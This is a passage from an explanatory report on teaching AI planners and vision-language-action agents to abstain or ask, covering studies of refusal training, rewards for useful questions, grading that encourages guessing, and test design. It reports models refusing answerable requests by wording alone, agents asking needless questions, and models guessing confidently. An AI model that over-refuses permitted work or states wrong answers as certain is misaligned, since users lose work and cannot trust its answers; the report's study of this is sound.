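| Fine-tuned | 83% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, random images | 83% | 11% |
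| Fine-tuned, text only | 86% | 13% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 86% | 16% |

The fine-tuned model scored very well on the measures in the previous table, but it did as well with random images, so it had learned which questions sound unanswerable. It also gave the same response to the same question in different scenes, even when the correct response differed. A planner with this habit would decline to say what a carton weighs even if it were on a scale with a readable display.

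In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model called IVA to reject impossible instructions. Their project page, *IVA*, describes nine simulated tasks with 800 training episodes each. About 65% of the episodes included a request for something plausible but absent, such as "open the middle block" when the robot faces a drawer. Another 20% included an absurd request, such as "open the top elephant". The model learned to predict the arm's next movement and also to write a correction or suggest an alternative.

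In 225 test episodes, IVA detected all of the plausible false requests and 98% of the absurd ones. It completed 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, against 38.7% for LLaRVA, the VLA used for comparison. So the training did no obvious harm to ordinary performance, but both success rates have a margin of error of about eight points. If IVA wrongly refused one ordinary request in ten, its success rate would drop by only about four points, which would be easy to miss in a test of this size.

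The test used the same nine tasks as the training, with objects in new positions. Hsieh and colleagues call the absurd requests "out-of-domain", but the training data included requests of that kind. Many of the false requests can also be recognised from the words alone, such as a request to open a block. A version without images, like the one Wu and colleagues tried, would show how much IVA relies on the scene. None of the examples depends on weight, friction or strength.

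*VLN-NF* (2026) tests navigation agents on instructions to find objects that aren't there. The agent has to explore before it can conclude that an object is missing, so simply adding a "not found" action could make it give up too early.

### Rewarding an agent for asking

An agent can also learn by trial and error. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, trained a small VLA in 63 simulated home layouts. In a typical task, someone asks for "the cup" but wants a particular one of several, and the agent can ask yes-or-no questions about its appearance, location or size. At each step $t$, the agent receives the reward

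$$r_t = r_1\,[\text{success}] + r_2\,[\text{subgoal}] + r_3\,[\text{useful question}] - r_4\,[\text{over budget}] - r_5,$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term is a small penalty for every step, to discourage dawdling. To decide which questions were useful, a language model used information from the simulator that the agent couldn't see, including which cup the person wanted.

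Ramrakhya and colleagues tested the agent in 20 new layouts, and also on harder tasks in those layouts that needed more questions than the training tasks. The question ratio is the number of questions asked divided by the minimum number needed.

| Agent | Success, new layouts | Question ratio | Success, harder tasks | Question ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with images, no training | 25% | 1.9 | 20% | 1.1 |
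| Trained to imitate about 40,000 examples | 48% | 1.5 | 34% | 0.8 |
| Rewarded for success and subgoals only | 35% | 3.8 | 17% | 2.9 |
| Rewarded for useful questions too | 90% | 2.6 | 65% | 2.5 |

An agent rewarded only for final success never completed a task, so the reward for useful questions matters. But the best agent asked about two and a half times as many questions as necessary, even though the reward penalised every question beyond the minimum. Other versions with a larger question budget succeeded more often and asked more questions. The penalty was evidently too weak to outweigh the gain from asking. In CoFineLLM, by contrast, training aims to reduce the number of questions.

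Every task in this study calls for at least one question, so the results can't show whether the agent would also question someone unnecessarily after a clear instruction. The questions are about what the person wants, not physical facts. A similar reward could perhaps teach a robot to test a carton's weight, because a simulator stores the mass and can check whether a test lift led to a better grip. None of the training studies here tried this.

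### Whether grading teaches models to guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that most grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, which is never less than abstaining earns. This holds even for a birthday picked at random, where $p = 1/365$.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One abstains on the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 7.5 of them right on average, and scores 77.5. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score $77.5 - 22.5 = 55$. Kalai and colleagues think that developers who optimise for ordinary benchmarks therefore get models that guess. They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra tests for false answers wouldn't outweigh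 the many that reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes a similar argument and lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) accepts the basic argument but limits it in two ways. First, the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where a random guess always has some chance of being right. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has at least a faint idea of the answer. Second, new scoring rules directly change training only where a benchmark is also used as training data. They could still matter indirectly, because developers may use leaderboard scores to choose between versions of a model.

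Gemini 3.1 Pro's large improvement from one sentence fits the idea that models learn to answer whether or not they know, though it can't show that grading is the cause. Better grading also wouldn't make a model's confidence accurate. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offer 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong one, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A planner that is 99.9% sure about using a tailstock on thin brass would still answer, even if it was wrong.

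Kalai and colleagues expect models to give some false answers however they are graded. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they show that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. Some workshop knowledge, such as the quirks of a particular machine, may be of this kind. But the relation between a rod's length and its bending follows a simple pattern and appears in many textbooks, so errors about it need a different explanation.

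### Training on the agent's own errors

Training on existing sets of unanswerable questions teaches a model, at best, to notice missing evidence. The lathe planner wrongly treats bending as proportional to length, but a question about a 200 mm rod that includes all the necessary information would still be labeled "answer". If training rewards the planner for answering such questions whether or not its figure is right, the planner becomes more likely to state its wrong figure confidently.

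A trainer could instead base labels on the planner's own errors, running each complete question repeatedly, as a tester does when looking for gaps. Questions the planner reliably gets right keep the label "answer", and those it reliably gets wrong are labeled "abstain". These labels fit only that planner and become outdated when training changes what it knows.

When a model makes a known error, teaching it the right answer is usually better than training it to abstain, but can have side effects. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced false answers and later increased them. Training to abstain is worthwhile mainly if the model also learns to abstain where it would make errors that nobody has found yet.

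Reinforcement learning can use the model's errors without separate labels. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only on questions the model gets right more than 30% of the time. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reward for "I don't know" on several models and datasets, including maths problems. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss in performance, particularly for larger models. Prior training on examples of abstention could also raise recall, perhaps because a model that never says "I don't know" never receives the reward for it.

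It is unclear how far such training would carry over to new false beliefs. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, errors from strong but misleading associations looked much like correct answers inside the model, which gives training little basis for telling them apart. The planner might learn only to abstain on slender rods, which would be useful but wouldn't help with a false belief about how much a part expands when heated. For physical tasks, the source of the right answers also matters, because a simulator that leaves out bending would reward the planner for ignoring it.

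### A before-and-after test

To measure the effect of a new prompt or further training, the owner should write the test before making the change and keep the test items out of the examples used in the prompt or training. The lathe planner's test needs at least four kinds of item.

| Item | Example | Desired result after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, reliably right before | 100 mm rod, all values given | Still answers correctly |
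| Needed fact missing | The same rod without its diameter | Abstains or asks |
| Irrelevant fact missing | The same rod without its colour | Still answers correctly |
| Complete, reliably wrong before | 200 mm rod, all values given | Abstains, or answers correctly |

Each kind should appear with familiar objects and wording, with only the objects changed, with only the wording changed, and with both changed. A new object could be a plastic pipe clamped at one end or a shelf bracket. New wording could ask how far the cutter will push the tip aside, without using the word "bend". If the improvement disappears with the pipe, the agent has learned only about rods, and if it disappears with the new wording, the agent has learned only to respond to a particular phrase.

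For an agent that uses images, some questions should stay the same while the picture changes, for example from a carton on a readable scale to the same carton with no scale.

The tester should choose the reliably wrong items from one set of runs and measure the "before" rate on a fresh set. An agent that got an item wrong five times by bad luck will tend to do better on it in the next run, even if nothing has changed.

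The test needs more answerable items than any other kind, because even a small rise in false abstention matters when most jobs are ordinary. If an agent wrongly abstains on none of 100 answerable items, its true false-abstention rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 items, again with no wrong abstentions. The owner should also rerun the agent's ordinary jobs from start to finish, since a planner may answer every test question properly and still interrupt a routine job to ask about a detail it doesn't need, such as the colour of the rod.
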